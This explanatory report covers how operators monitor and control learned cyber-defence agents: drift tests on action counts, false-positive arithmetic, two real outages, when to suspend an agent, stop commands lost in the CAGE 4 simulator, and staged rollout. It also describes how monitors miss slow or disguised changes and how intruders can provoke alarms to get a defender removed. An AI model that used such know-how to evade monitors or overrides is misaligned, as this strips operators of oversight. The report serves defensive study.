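A daily comparison can miss a modest change that persists. The cumulative-sum test, which can find slow drift in alerts, also works on counts of actions. The statistician E. S. Page described it in 1954, and *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift* (2024) applies it to machinery. Each day, the test takes the number of machines isolated, subtracts the normal mean and an allowance k, and adds the result to a running total that can't fall below zero. It raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold h.

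Suppose the agent normally isolates 4 machines a day, with an allowance of k = 1.5 and an alarm threshold of h = 9. If it starts to isolate 7 a day, each day adds 7 − 4 − 1.5 = 1.5 to the total. The total reaches 9 on day 6 and 10.5 on day 7, when it exceeds the threshold and raises the alarm. A single day with 15 isolations adds 9.5 and raises the alarm at once.

This version detects only increases. To detect an agent that has stopped acting, a second total adds the mean minus the day's count minus k each day. If isolations fall from 4 a day to none, this second total grows by 2.5 a day and raises an alarm on day 4.

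Lowering the threshold gives an earlier warning but more false alarms. With h = 4 instead of 9, the alarm for a lasting rise to 7 a day would come on day 3 instead of day 7. If normal daily counts are independent and follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 4, the threshold of 4 gives a false alarm about every two months, while the threshold of 9 gives one about every four years. In general, the delay grows with the logarithm of the time between false alarms and shrinks as the change gets larger (*Trivium*, 2026). Real counts tend to be burstier than a Poisson distribution, for example when an update sets off alerts on many machines at once, so false alarms would be more frequent than these figures suggest.

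The right balance between false alarms and delay depends on what an alarm leads to. *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) describes a learned security agent whose monitor reports drift only when three different tests agree. This slows detection, but the researchers accept the delay because a false alarm can make the system throw away useful training data. Delay is more serious for a defence agent that can isolate servers. If it isolates 15 in an hour, a count at the end of the day comes too late, so an operator needs hourly counts as well. Whatever the settings, a change can stay below the threshold if it is slow or if somebody has deliberately made it look ordinary.

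The detection delay also depends on the agent. *Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change* (2023) points out that some policies reveal a change in their environment sooner than others, because the actions they choose produce more informative data. By the same logic, an agent that acts 6% of the time gives a monitor of its actions much less data than one that acts a third of the time.

Monitoring each agent separately can miss a change in the whole system, a problem that *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) illustrates with customer-service agents. If each of CAGE 4's five defenders went from 4 isolations a day to 5, none of their totals would tend to grow, because a daily count must be above 5.5 to add to the total. But isolations across the network would rise from 20 a day to 25, which a test on the combined count could detect. According to *Online Change-point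 Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a change in one agent's policy can also alter what the others observe, so the first alarm may not come from the agent that changed first.

### How well monitors of actions have worked

Rice and colleagues know of no learned defender in production, so there are no published results from monitoring one there. In the closest study, Samaddar and colleagues built a monitor for the CAGE 2 simulation that checks combinations of observations and actions but doesn't compare the agent's mix of actions with a baseline. Results for other kinds of agent come from simulations and recorded runs.

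*Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026), a study of AI agents in finance, compared a monitor based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence with one that only counted a prohibited action. The simulated agents chose among eight actions. In half of the 200 runs, they first shifted among permitted actions for 70 steps, and then the prohibited action became more common. With both monitors limited to false alarms in at most 5% of normal runs, the divergence monitor gave a median warning of 65 steps before the violation, compared with 12 for the simple count. This result follows largely from the design, because the divergence monitor had 70 steps of changing behaviour to detect before the prohibited action became more common. The paper acknowledges this and says such a monitor can miss harm that leaves the proportions of actions unchanged and can raise alarms about harmless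 changes.

*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) used recorded runs of language-model agents to build a monitor that learned the usual order of actions and intervened when an agent looped or got stuck. On runs by a coding agent, 85.9% of the interventions were in runs that went on to fail, but most runs failed, so intervening at random would have been right nearly as often. The monitor's lift, which is this precision divided by the share of all runs that fail, was only 1.02. The best lift was 1.27, on airline customer-service tasks. On another set of coding tasks, precision was 16% and the lift was 1.00. Tests of such a monitor on a defence agent should also compare its precision with the overall failure rate.

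### A fault or a fitting response

A good defender should depart from its usual pattern when a new attack arrives. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026) gives CAGE 2's attackers new actions, then retrains the defenders so that they change their behaviour in response. An agent that isolates 15 machines in a day may be malfunctioning or stopping a fast-moving intruder. If a network has six serious outbreaks a year and the agent malfunctions once, even a monitor that flags only real departures from the usual pattern would raise six alarms about appropriate responses and one about a fault.

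The conditional comparison removes some of these alarms. In the office example, the agent tripled its share of restores because there were more exploit alerts, and the conditional divergence stayed at zero. This works when the new attack produces more alerts of a familiar kind, but there is no baseline for a completely new circumstance.

Replaying the day's observations through a saved copy of the agent can narrow down the cause of a departure. If the copy gives each action the same probability that the live agent recorded, the agent hasn't changed, and the departure came from what it observed. If the probabilities differ, something has altered the agent or its settings. *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (2025) uses similar reasoning, holding a policy fixed so that changes in the sequence of states point to a change in the environment. If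 an agent keeps learning after release, the operator would need saved weights from each stage.

Replay can show whether the agent or the situation has changed, but someone still has to investigate whether the agent's actions were right. An unchanged agent can respond badly, as KEEP did against Wrecker.

Another reply is that an alarm only prompts someone to look at the agent. *Recursive Governance* sets two thresholds. If a departure exceeds the first, a person reviews the agent while it keeps running. If it exceeds 1.5 times the first threshold, the agent is taken out of service. In the paper's simulation, ten normal agents scored at most 0.9 times the first threshold and seven altered ones scored at least 3.3 times, so none fell between the two thresholds, where the decision would have been hard.

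Automatically shutting down a network defender at the second threshold could be dangerous, because a large departure is unusual but isn't evidence that the agent's behaviour is wrong. An appropriate response to a major attack may be the largest departure the agent ever makes, so the shutdown could remove the defender when it is most needed.

Sometimes an agent fails by not changing its behavior. If exploit alerts triple but the agent restores no more machines than usual, its overall mix of actions looks normal, but comparing its actions with those expected for that number of alerts can show that it is neglecting them. If the intruder sets off no alerts and the agent acts as usual, neither the overall mix nor the comparison based on alerts will reveal the intrusion.

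## Detecting and explaining a spike in false positives

An operator can see that an agent wiped 200 machines today instead of the usual 100, but the count doesn't show how many of those machines were healthy. Somebody has to check individual cases to find out, and then work out what changed.

Security teams use the term "false positive" for two different events. A false alert is a report of hostile activity that never happened. A false mitigation is an action against a machine or traffic that was not compromised or hostile. Either can occur without the other. For example, an agent may analyse a PC after a false alert, find nothing and leave it alone, which involves no false mitigation. Wiping a web server after a true alert about a failed attack is a false mitigation, even though the alert was correct.

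Many true alerts don't call for a restore. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied a working security operations centre, the team that handles an organisation's alerts. It received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, and only 0.01% of them were linked to a successful attack. Another 27% came from failed attacks, and 49% were benign triggers, which correctly report suspicious-looking activity that has a legitimate explanation. Blocking the source of a failed attack may be correct even though wiping its target is not, so a team has to judge the action as well as the alert.

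### How precision can fall when the agent stays the same

Suppose an agent checks 10,000 machines once a day, and 10 of them are compromised. It acts on 90% of the compromised machines and 1% of the healthy ones. That gives 10 × 0.9 = 9 correct mitigations and 9,990 × 0.01, or about 100, wrong ones. Its precision is therefore 9/109, or about 8%.

| Situation | Machines checked | Compromised | Error rate on healthy machines | Correct mitigations | Wrong mitigations | Precision |
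|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 10,000 | 10 | 1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Larger network | 20,000 | 20 | 1% | 18 | 200 | 8% |
| Less accurate agent | 10,000 | 10 | 2% | 9 | 200 | 4% |
| Fewer attacks | 10,000 | 1 | 1% | 0.9 | 100 | 0.9% |
| Outbreak | 10,000 | 122 | 1% | 110 | 99 | 53% |

When the network doubles in size, the agent makes twice as many wrong mitigations, even though it is as accurate as before. If the network stays the same size but the agent's error rate doubles, precision falls to about 4%. If only one machine is compromised, precision falls below 1% with no change in the agent.

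These differences are hard to see in the total number of mitigations. When attacks become rarer, the total falls from 109 to 101, which is within normal daily variation. A doubled error rate and an outbreak on 122 machines both raise it to about 209, but 4% of the mitigations are correct when the error rate doubles and 53% are correct during the outbreak.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this argument to intrusion detectors. He imagined a small installation that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that catches all 20 needs a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At 1 in 1,000, only 2% are genuine, and Axelsson expected that nobody would respond to them. A defence agent keeps responding however many false alerts it receives,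 so the harm falls on the people whose machines it wipes.

Precision measured in a simulator can also be misleadingly high. KEEP's 45.6% precision comes from a simulation in which an intruder was present on 18.9% of machine-steps. If an intruder were present on only 0.1% of machine-steps, and the ratio between KEEP's rates of restoring compromised and healthy machines stayed the same, its precision would be about 0.4%.

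### Late and missing labels

To calculate precision on a live network, a team needs individual mitigations labeled as correct or incorrect. User complaints are the fastest source of labels and may arrive within minutes, but they are evidence of disruption rather than error. Someone whose infected PC has just been wiped may complain, while a mistaken server restart at night may draw no complaints.

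Analyst review is slower, and analysts also make mistakes. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, researchers showed real alarms to 12 employees of a security operations centre. The employees correctly distinguished true alarms from false ones in 83% of cases but could seldom give a correct justification.

Errors at that rate would badly distort a precision estimate. Suppose analysts misjudge 17% of both correct and wrong mitigations. On an ordinary day in the example, they would approve 7.5 of the 9 correct mitigations and 17 of the 100 wrong ones, for an apparent precision of 22%. If the agent's error rate then doubled, apparent precision would fall only to 20%, while true precision would fall from 8% to 4%.

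Forensic examination is more reliable but slow. Yang and colleagues found that investigations after an attack took 53 days on average. A team can also keep copies of suspicious files and rescan them when new malware signatures come out, which may reveal that a restore that seemed unnecessary was justified.

Delays in labeling can create a false spike. Users and analysts may identify half of yesterday's wrong mitigations by this morning, while confirming the correct ones takes weeks. Precision calculated from the available labels will then always look worst for the most recent days. To avoid this, the team can compare the labels for yesterday's mitigations with the labels that earlier mitigations had when they were a day old, and run the cumulative-sum test on those counts.

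Examining a random sample of mitigations avoids the bias of relying on complaints, but the sample has to be large. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing 8% precision from 4% at the usual significance threshold, a team would need to examine nearly 600 mitigations from each period. Long before examining that many, the team would notice that the number of mitigations had doubled, but they couldn't tell from the increase alone whether the agent was making more mistakes.

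Restoring a machine can destroy the evidence of whether it was compromised. The restore overwrites the disk and clears the memory, where some malware leaves its only traces. Afterwards, the machine looks clean whether or not there was an intruder, and a lack of further alerts is consistent with either case. Network logs kept elsewhere survive, and copying the disk and memory beforehand would preserve more evidence, but it would also give any intruder extra time. Blocking a connection, by contrast, leaves the machine intact for inspection. A precision figure based only on cases where investigators could determine whether the machine was compromised may therefore reflect the agent's milder actions more than its restores.

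### Telling five causes apart

The same rise in confirmed mistakes can have several causes, which leave different traces.

| Cause | Traces | A useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty sensor | Mistakes cluster on machines that share a sensor or its software, and readings may be missing, frozen or impossible | Compare the readings with those of a separate sensor |
| Network change | Mistakes start after an installation or maintenance job, and separate sensors confirm the activity | Match the affected machines against the change records |
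| New policy version | Mistakes start with a release, while the alerts remain much as they were | Give the old and new versions the same saved observations |
| Fewer real attacks | Precision falls, but the number of wrong mitigations stays level | Calculate the error rate on healthy machines |
| Deliberate provocation | The activity comes from a few machines and changes after the agent responds | Examine those machines and look for an intrusion elsewhere |

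Suppose wrong mitigations rise from 100 to 200 a day on the network of 10,000 machines, and one sensor covers 2,000 of those machines. If the fault affected the whole network equally, about 20 of the extra 100 mistakes would occur on that sensor's machines. If 95 occur there instead, the error rate on those machines has risen from 1% to 5.75%, while the rate elsewhere has barely changed. That suggests the cause is the sensor or something else those machines have in common, such as a recent software update.

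The timing of a spike can help identify its cause, but coincidences are common. If the security team changes something on one day in five, a spike with an unrelated cause has a 20% chance of starting on a day with a change. Replaying today's observations through the old policy version gives stronger evidence of whether a policy update caused the spike.

Deliberate provocation by an intruder is the easiest cause to confuse with the others. A forged alert looks like a sensor fault because a separate sensor contradicts both, but a fault usually affects every machine that uses the sensor, while an intruder can forge data only where it has access. A real but harmless probe looks like a network change because the activity did happen. However, a change such as a backup job follows its schedule whatever the agent does. An intruder trying to make the agent wipe a server has a reason to stop once the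 server is wiped, and may be active on another machine while the agent is busy.

### Cloudflare's outage of November 2025

Two well-documented failures of automated defences show how much longer explanation can take than detection. Neither system learned its responses by reinforcement learning.

Cloudflare carries web traffic for other companies' sites. A machine-learning model gives each request a bot score, which indicates whether a program is likely to have sent the request, and customters can write rules that block probable bots. Every few minutes, Cloudflare's systems rebuild a file that lists the model's inputs, called features.

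According to Cloudflare (2025), the trouble began at 11:05 UTC on 18 November, when engineers changed the permissions on a database. The query that builds the feature file then returned duplicate entries, which raised the number of features from about 60 to above the traffic software's limit of 200. Sites on the newer version of that software showed error pages. The older version kept working but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers' bot-blocking rules also blocked genuine visitors. Cloudflare describes these false positives as numerous but gives no figure.

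The bad file reached customers at 11:28, an automated test detected a problem at 11:31, and staff began investigating a minute later. By 13:37 they were confident that the file was the trigger. They distributed a correct version at 14:30, and all services were working normally by 17:06.

The investigation was difficult partly because the service kept recovering and then failing again. Engineers were updating the database gradually, so each five-minute rebuild could produce either a good file or a bad one. This pattern made staff suspect an attack, and their suspicion grew when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, happened to fail too. ThousandEyes (2025), an outside service that monitors the internet, found that servers were returning errors and that network connections were not the problem.

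Checking the number of features before publication could have stopped the file before 11:28. On the older software, monitoring bot scores could have raised an alarm almost as soon as the bad file arrived, because every visitor suddenly had the same score. This would not have required data on which visitors were human. Staff could have looked for the cause by comparing the times of the failures with the times of the rebuilds, though this is much easier to think of afterwards. Cloudflare has since said it will check its own configuration files as strictly as it checks data from users.

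### Microsoft's Azure outage of July 2024

On the day of an outage, 30 July 2024, Microsoft initially suggested that an error in its defences had amplified a flooding attack (quoted in The Stack, 2024). In such an attack, many machines send a service more traffic than it can handle.

Workspot's *Azure Network Infrastructure* (2024) reproduces Microsoft's preliminary review, which gives a different sequence of events. The flood lasted from 10:15 to 10:45 UTC, and an automated protection service handled it with little effect on customers. The harm began at 11:45, as the service was returning traffic to its normal routes. A local power cut prevented the routes at one European site from updating, so traffic within Europe continued to pass through the protection service. That would have been harmless by itself, but an unrelated configuration error also sent traffic from outside Europe through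 the service, and the resulting congestion slowed or broke connections in several regions.

The defence made things worse only after the attack had ended. Rerouting traffic was correct at 10:15 but wrong at 11:45, so an auditor who judged each mitigation only when it started would have found no mistake. A monitor should therefore also record how long each mitigation stays in force and whether the reason for it still holds.

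Microsoft's monitoring detected the effects at 11:47. According to *Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), an unofficial copy of a fuller Microsoft timeline, Microsoft linked them to one European site at 12:10 and confirmed congestion at 12:55. Rerouting had removed most of the harm by 13:58. At 16:15, engineers found a device that was still attracting traffic after the control system had sent it a command to stop.

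A monitor that compared the routes the control system had ordered with the routes in use could have shown the mismatch at about 11:45. Traffic from other continents arriving at the European protection system would have been another warning. Microsoft planned to better monitor protection equipment that still carries traffic but no longer responds to the control system. It also planned better checks for invalid configurations, which might have found the underlying error before the attack.

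### What a needless reset costs an industrial plant

A needless restart can be more serious in a factory or waterworks than in an office because it can interrupt a physical process. In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) trained an agent for operational technology (OT), the computers that monitor and control industrial equipment. DARPA's CASTLE programme supported the work.

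The emulated plant has two water tanks, a controller for each, and three supervisory computers. Every 30 seconds, the agent receives six counts of network packets. It can either do nothing or reset one supervisory computer, the process that runs one tank, or everything. A reset reboots the target and changes its login details and network address.

Le and Stadler ran attacks on this plant for 40,000 periods of 30 seconds, or about 14 days, and recorded the traffic. They used the recordings to build a simulator and trained the agent there. The objective was to minimise a total cost:

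| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| Tank process corrupted by the attacker | 10 per period |
| Reset of one tank process | 3 |
| Reset of one supervisory computer | 2 |
| Reset of everything | 12 |

A reset carries the same penalty whether or not the plant needed it, so needlessly resetting a tank process counts as much as leaving one corrupted for 9 seconds. These values don't measure what a restart would cost a real plant, because Le and Stadler chose them for their model. They note that a reset can temporarily disrupt operations, but in their model every reset takes effect immediately, and they leave operational safety for future work.

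The costs assigned to resets and corruption determine how many needless resets are acceptable. Le and Stadler compared their agent with a fixed rule that resets a tank process when the expected cost of corruption in the current period exceeds the cost of a reset. Because a reset costs 3 points and a period of corruption costs 10, the rule resets the process when the probability of corruption is above 30%. Just above that threshold, about seven in ten resets would be needless even if the rule worked as intended. If a reset cost 12 points, the rule would never reset a process, because a period of certain corruption costs only 10.

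Le and Stadler's best agent keeps a running estimate of how far an intruder has got. On the emulated plant, its costs came close to those of an agent that could see the plant's true state. But they report only total costs, so the number of needless resets is unknown. In their model, every reset also returns a computer to the same clean state, whatever its condition before, so you can't tell from the state afterwards whether the reset was needed.

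Every test included an attacker. Pogorelec (2026), in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, points out that the agent's estimates rely on a model of how that attacker behaves. This matters for false positives because most plants are free of attackers most of the time. Suppose a pattern of packet counts is 20 times as likely during an attack as at other times. If attacks are under way half the time, the pattern means a 95% chance of an attack. If they are under way 0.01% of the time, the chance is 0.2%. An agent that assumed the higher attack rate at a plant that is rarely attacked could repeatedly reset healthy equipment.

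The resets could also mislead the agent. Modelling how traffic depends on both the plant's state and the agent's actions would have required about 100 million measurements, so Le and Stadler assumed that traffic depends only on the attacker's actions. If computers reconnecting after a reset produced traffic that resembled a scan, the agent could not have learned to tell the two apart in the simulator.

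### When few false positives are a bad sign

An agent that never acts has no false positives. Axelsson makes the same point about detectors, which can reach a false-alarm rate of zero by raising no alarms.

Precision can also improve as an agent becomes less useful. Suppose the agent on the 10,000-machine network becomes more cautious, acting on 30% of compromised machines instead of 90%, and on 0.2% of healthy ones instead of 1%. Wrong mitigations fall from 100 a day to 20, and precision rises from 8% to 13%. But the agent now misses 7 of the 10 compromised machines instead of 1. Users notice the drop in wrong mitigations at once, while the missed intrusions may stay hidden for months.

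A sudden fall in false positives also needs investigating, because a failed sensor could cause it. The security team can measure missed attacks directly by running harmless tests on selected machines, for example with Atomic Red Team, and counting how many the agent responds to. With 50 tests a month, the original agent would respond to about 45 and the cautious one to about 15. The team knows the correct answer for each test immediately, although real intruders may be harder to detect than the tests.

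## What to do after a failed test or an alarm

If an agent fails a test before release, it can stay out of service until somebody has repaired it. An alarm on a live network is harder to deal with, because an operator usually has to act before anyone knows whether the agent is at fault. Forensic results can take weeks, and a faulty agent could wipe hundreds of machines in that time. But restricting the agent weakens the defence, perhaps in the middle of an attack.

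The table lists the possible responses from mildest to most severe.

| Response | When it helps | Cost during a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| Closer watch | The evidence of a fault is weak | A faulty agent keeps acting |
| Fewer permitted actions | The fault concerns one type of action or machine | The agent can't take those actions when they are needed |
| Human approval | People can judge the cases better than the agent | Every response waits for a person |
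| Earlier version | The trouble began with a new release | Old weaknesses return |
| Fallback | The whole policy is in doubt | The network relies on simpler rules or slower people |
| Switching off with no replacement | The agent does more harm than an intruder would | Nothing responds until people take over |

A daily cap on mitigations is one way to permit fewer actions. On the network of 10,000 machines described earlier, the agent makes about 109 mitigations on an ordinary day and 209 during an outbreak, 110 of them correct. A cap of 150 would not affect ordinary days and would stop a runaway agent early. In the outbreak, though, the agent would reach the cap after about 79 correct mitigations, leaving 31 compromised machines it would otherwise have dealt with.

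Human approval takes a lot of staff time. At ten minutes per case, 109 mitigations a day take 18 hours of work and 209 take 35. The delay also gives an intruder more time. Suppose the agent in the thirteen-machine game wants to restore the critical server, and a person who is always right takes five steps to answer. If there is an intruder, the delay loses 10 points a step, or 50 in total. If there isn't, the person saves the 1 point that a needless restore would lose. Asking is worthwhile only if 50p < 1 − p, where p is the probability of an intruder, which means p must be below 1/51, or about 2%. If a hospital set the penalty for needlessly restoring that server at 100 points, asking would be worthwhile for any p below about 67%.

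A team can quickly go back to an earlier version if it has kept the old weights, settings and surrounding code. Rice and colleagues produced three agents by continuing KEEP's training against a milder Wrecker. Two of them did worse than the original, so going back would have helped in those cases. It doesn't help against an attacker that exploits a weakness both versions share.

A fallback should be tested against the same attacks as the agent it replaces. The hand-written rule in the Swedish emulated network stopped the attack tool, but it shut down far more than necessary. Even an agent that loses badly to an attacker can be far better than no agent. In CAGE 4, doing nothing scores −6,593, while the retrained KEEP scored −2,084 against Trident.

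### When suspension pays

Suppose that leaving a faulty agent running causes a loss of 40 units, and that suspending a sound one and switching to the fallback causes a loss of 5. Both losses are measured relative to the right choice, which has a loss of zero.

| | Agent is faulty | Agent is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it running | 40 | 0 |
| Suspend it | 0 | 5 |

If the probability of a fault is p, the expected loss is 40p for leaving the agent running and 5(1 − p) for suspending it. Suspension has the lower expected loss when 40p > 5(1 − p), which means p > 5/45, or 1 in 9. Just above that threshold, suspension is the right policy even though nearly eight out of nine suspended agents would be sound.

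The probability of a fault after an alarm depends on how often the monitor raises false alarms. Suppose the agent is faulty in 20 of every 1,000 weeks, and the monitor raises an alarm in 90% of those weeks and in 5% of the other 980. That gives 18 alarms with a fault and 49 without, so the probability of a fault after an alarm is 18/67, or 27%, and it is better to suspend the agent. If the monitor raised alarms in 20% of the weeks without a fault, the probability would be about 8%, and it would be better to leave the agent running.

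Limiting the agent to actions that are easy to undo may be better than either suspending it or leaving it alone. Suppose this limit leads to a loss of 10 units if the agent is faulty and 1 if it is sound. It then has the lowest expected loss of the three choices whenever the probability of a fault is between about 3% and 29%. At 27%, its expected loss is 3.4 units, compared with 3.7 for suspension and 10.7 for leaving the agent alone.

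Suspending a sound agent can also do more harm during an attack. If an intruder is active and the fallback is weak, the harm might be 60 units instead of 5. The probability of a fault needed to justify suspension then rises to 60/(60 + 40), or 60%, so an alarm that indicates a 27% chance of a fault is no longer enough.

### When an attacker wants the agent suspended

An intruder who can raise false alarms can use them to get the defending agent removed. Raising them may not be difficult, because forged alerts or a burst of noisy probes can make the agent restore far more machines than usual, which will set off a monitor of its actions.

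In the example above, suspending the agent after every alarm costs 49 × 5 = 245 units over 1,000 weeks, while ignoring every alarm costs 18 × 40 = 720. Automatic suspension therefore saves 475 units, provided that nobody is causing alarms on purpose. Suppose instead that intruders provoke extra alarms and attack while the agent is suspended, and that each attack costs 60 units. Eight such attacks over the same period, or about one every two and a half years, would cost 480 units and cancel the saving.

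Past alarms are a poor guide to this risk, because intruders have little reason to provoke them until they know that an alarm leads to suspension. A team can make provocation less useful by improving the fallback. If an attack during a suspension caused a loss of 10 units instead of 60, it would take 48 such attacks to cancel the saving. The team can also suspend the agent only in the part of the network where the alarm arose, or ask for evidence from a source the intruder doesn't control. Replaying the day's observations through a saved copy of the agent can show whether the agent has changed. If it hasn't changed but responds harmfully to the intruder's activity, restricting the harmful action makes more sense than removing the whole defence.

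### Testing the override

In August 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave interim advice on AI agents of all kinds, summarised in Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*. It said organisations should always be able to halt an agent immediately. The NCSC had earlier advised teams to decide before deployment who can stop the agent, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports. But the stop command is also software and can fail without anyone noticing.

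In CAGE 4, for example, the simulator discards any instruction sent to a busy agent and gives no error message. According to the challenge's documentation, agents should wait until an action is complete, but the observation it describes doesn't include whether the agent is busy. KEEP and H-MARL Expert both have extra code that checks whether an agent is busy, but an instruction from a supervisor bypasses that check.

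Rice and colleagues measured the effect with a scripted supervisor that could read the simulator's true state. When an intruder held a machine, the script ordered the responsible agent to restore it, leaving at least 32 steps between orders to the same agent. The researchers ran 100 episodes in which the script sent orders immediately and 100 matching episodes in which it sent them only when an agent was idle. They did this against the standard attacker and the much harsher Wrecker.

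| | KEEP | H-MARL Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Time agents were busy, against Wrecker | 38.5% | 52.9% |
| Orders executed when sent immediately, against Wrecker | 60.5% | 35.8% |
| Orders executed when sent to idle agents, against Wrecker | 99.0% | 98.9% |
| Points gained per episode by waiting, against Wrecker | 172.7 | 316.3 |
| Points gained per episode by waiting, against the standard attacker | 25.3 | 27.6 |

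H-MARL's agents were idle 47.1% of the time, so orders sent at random moments would have succeeded about that often. Only 35.8% of the script's orders succeeded, which means it tended to send them when the agents were busier than usual. This is probably because an agent is busiest when intruders are in its part of the network, which is also when a supervisor most wants to intervene.

Some of the gain from waiting arises because the script assumed a lost order had worked and left that agent alone for 32 steps. A supervisor who noticed the failure and tried again would have lost less. The penalty for restores, which applies even to discarded ones, accounts for only about 12 of KEEP's 172.7 points and 21 of H-MARL's 316.3. At the standard setting, it accounts for a much larger share (11.9 of 25.3 points for KEEP and 20.6 of 27.6 for H-MARL).

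Supervision can lower the score. Against the standard attacker, H-MARL scored 24.3 points lower with immediate orders than with no supervisor. When the script waited for idle agents, the supervisor made no clear difference (a gain of 3.3 points, with a 95% interval from −6.2 to 13.8).

Sending orders faster doesn't help. In another test against Wrecker, the script could order up to 77 restores per episode, with no minimum gap between them. KEEP executed an average of 14.6 restores and scored −874. When the script waited for idle agents, KEEP executed 70.6 of 71 orders and scored the −328 mentioned earlier.

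The lost orders also misled the researchers into concluding at first that H-MARL was harder to direct than KEEP. Immediate orders recovered only 14.0% of the extra loss that Wrecker caused H-MARL, compared with 48.7% for KEEP. When the script waited, the figures were 58.7% for H-MARL and 67.3% for KEEP, with overlapping intervals.

A simple repair is to store an order until the agent is free. For KEEP, this worked about as well as choosing a new order once the agent was free. For H-MARL, it was 29.9 points worse, perhaps because some stored orders were out of date by the time they ran.

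This fault is specific to CAGE 4, and the results don't show how much a human supervisor would help. But commands also go wrong on real networks, as one did during Microsoft's 2024 outage.

A drill can reveal such faults before an emergency. The team sends the stop command when the agent is idle, when it is halfway through a restore, and when it is acting on many machines at once. Someone then checks the machines themselves, because a log of the orders sent doesn't show which ones took effect. The team also needs to know what happens to a half-finished restore, since stopping at the wrong moment could leave a server without a working system.

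### Shadow running

A new or repaired agent can enter service in stages. In shadow running, the agent receives live data, and its decisions are logged but not carried out. The existing defence continues to protect the network.

Logging the agent's decisions without carrying them out is a safe way to find out how it responds to real alerts. If it would have wiped 300 healthy PCs, the log will show it. The team can also compare its decisions with those of analysts and use the real data to set monitoring thresholds.

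Shadow running can't reveal the consequences of the agent's actions, because the agent never carries them out. When the network is in state s, the agent might choose action a while the existing defence takes action b. The logged next state is then drawn from P(s′ | s, b), but the team wants to know about P(s′ | s, a).

Suppose the shadow agent orders a restore of PC 3 at step 8, and an analyst cleans the PC at step 20. The PC still looks compromised until then, so the agent repeats its order at every step and the log contains 12 restores. One might have been enough if the agent had been in control. The log can also make an agent look safer than it is. Wiping a login server might cause hundreds of failed logins, which the agent might mistake for an attack and answer by wiping more servers. The login server stays up in shadow running, so none of this happens.

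The problem grows with time. If the agent and the existing defence have a 90% chance of choosing the same action at each step, independently of the other steps, the chance that they agree for 50 steps in a row is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. After a disagreement that matters, the log records a different incident from the one the agent would have faced. An agent's choices can greatly affect what follows. In CAGE 4, for example, KEEP's own random draws account for 89% of the variance in its scores.

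### Starting with a small part of the network

The team has to let the agent act somewhere to see the consequences, and staff PCs that are quick to rebuild are a sensible place to start. The team should decide beforehand which results would justify expanding the trial and which would end it. Information Security Buzz reports that a joint guide from the NCSC and partner agencies similarly advises starting with low-risk uses and putting resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency until standards and security tools improve.

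A small trial produces evidence slowly. If the agent carries out two mitigations a week for ten weeks and none causes serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 14% per mitigation, at 95% confidence. Harmless test attacks would add cases, though they may be easier to handle than real ones.

An agent that succeeds on staff PCs may still fail on servers, which have more users and more complicated dependencies. Some failures appear only at scale. Restoring two PCs at once may be easy, but restoring 200 could overload the system that supplies the clean images. Each expansion is therefore a new test, and the team needs a working way to return to the previous stage.

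### Low-risk actions or machine speed

People disagree about how far to go in automating defensive actions, and the NCSC has argued for both caution and speed. In its September 2026 post *One does not simply defend agentically*, Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, argues that attackers' problems are mostly technical, while defenders also have to answer to the organisation whose systems they might break. According to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, the post sets out a framework for estimating how risky each defensive action is, so that organisations can automate the lowest-risk ones first. These often involve advising a person without changing the system.

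The best argument for this order is that an automated defence acts every day, while serious attacks are rare. The agent on the 10,000-machine network wipes about 100 healthy machines on an ordinary day. Starting with advice gives the organisation a chance to discover such mistakes before they interrupt anyone's work. Chismon accepts that caution has a drawback, since he expects AI-enabled attacks to grow and thinks automated defence may struggle to keep up.

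Cyber Shield, a national programme that the NCSC described in July 2026, is a response to faster attacks. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* reports the NCSC's view that AI can already cut the time needed for reconnaissance and finding vulnerabilities from weeks to minutes. Under the plan, some AI agents would probe critical networks for weaknesses while others defended them in real time, under the control of the organisations that own the networks. The programme would rely on frontier AI models rather than agents like KEEP, but it raises the same question about how much an agent may do on its own.

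The argument for matching the attacker's speed is strongest when an intrusion is faster than any approval process. If an intruder reaches the critical server in 10 minutes and a person takes 30 to approve a response, the approval comes too late, however good that person's judgement. An agent that can only give advice would have the same problem.

Recent tests support part of this argument. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, although it had no deliberately planted route in. However, the models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled, and the NCSC cautions that the tests aren't evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

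Evidence from real attacks is more mixed. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. By late November, the NCSC was responding to a surge in criminal use of automated attack tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. Those tools mostly exploited basic weaknesses such as leaked passwords and faulty configurations. The NCSC expects agentic defence to become the best answer in time, but it recommends fixing basic weaknesses while agentic defence programmes mature.

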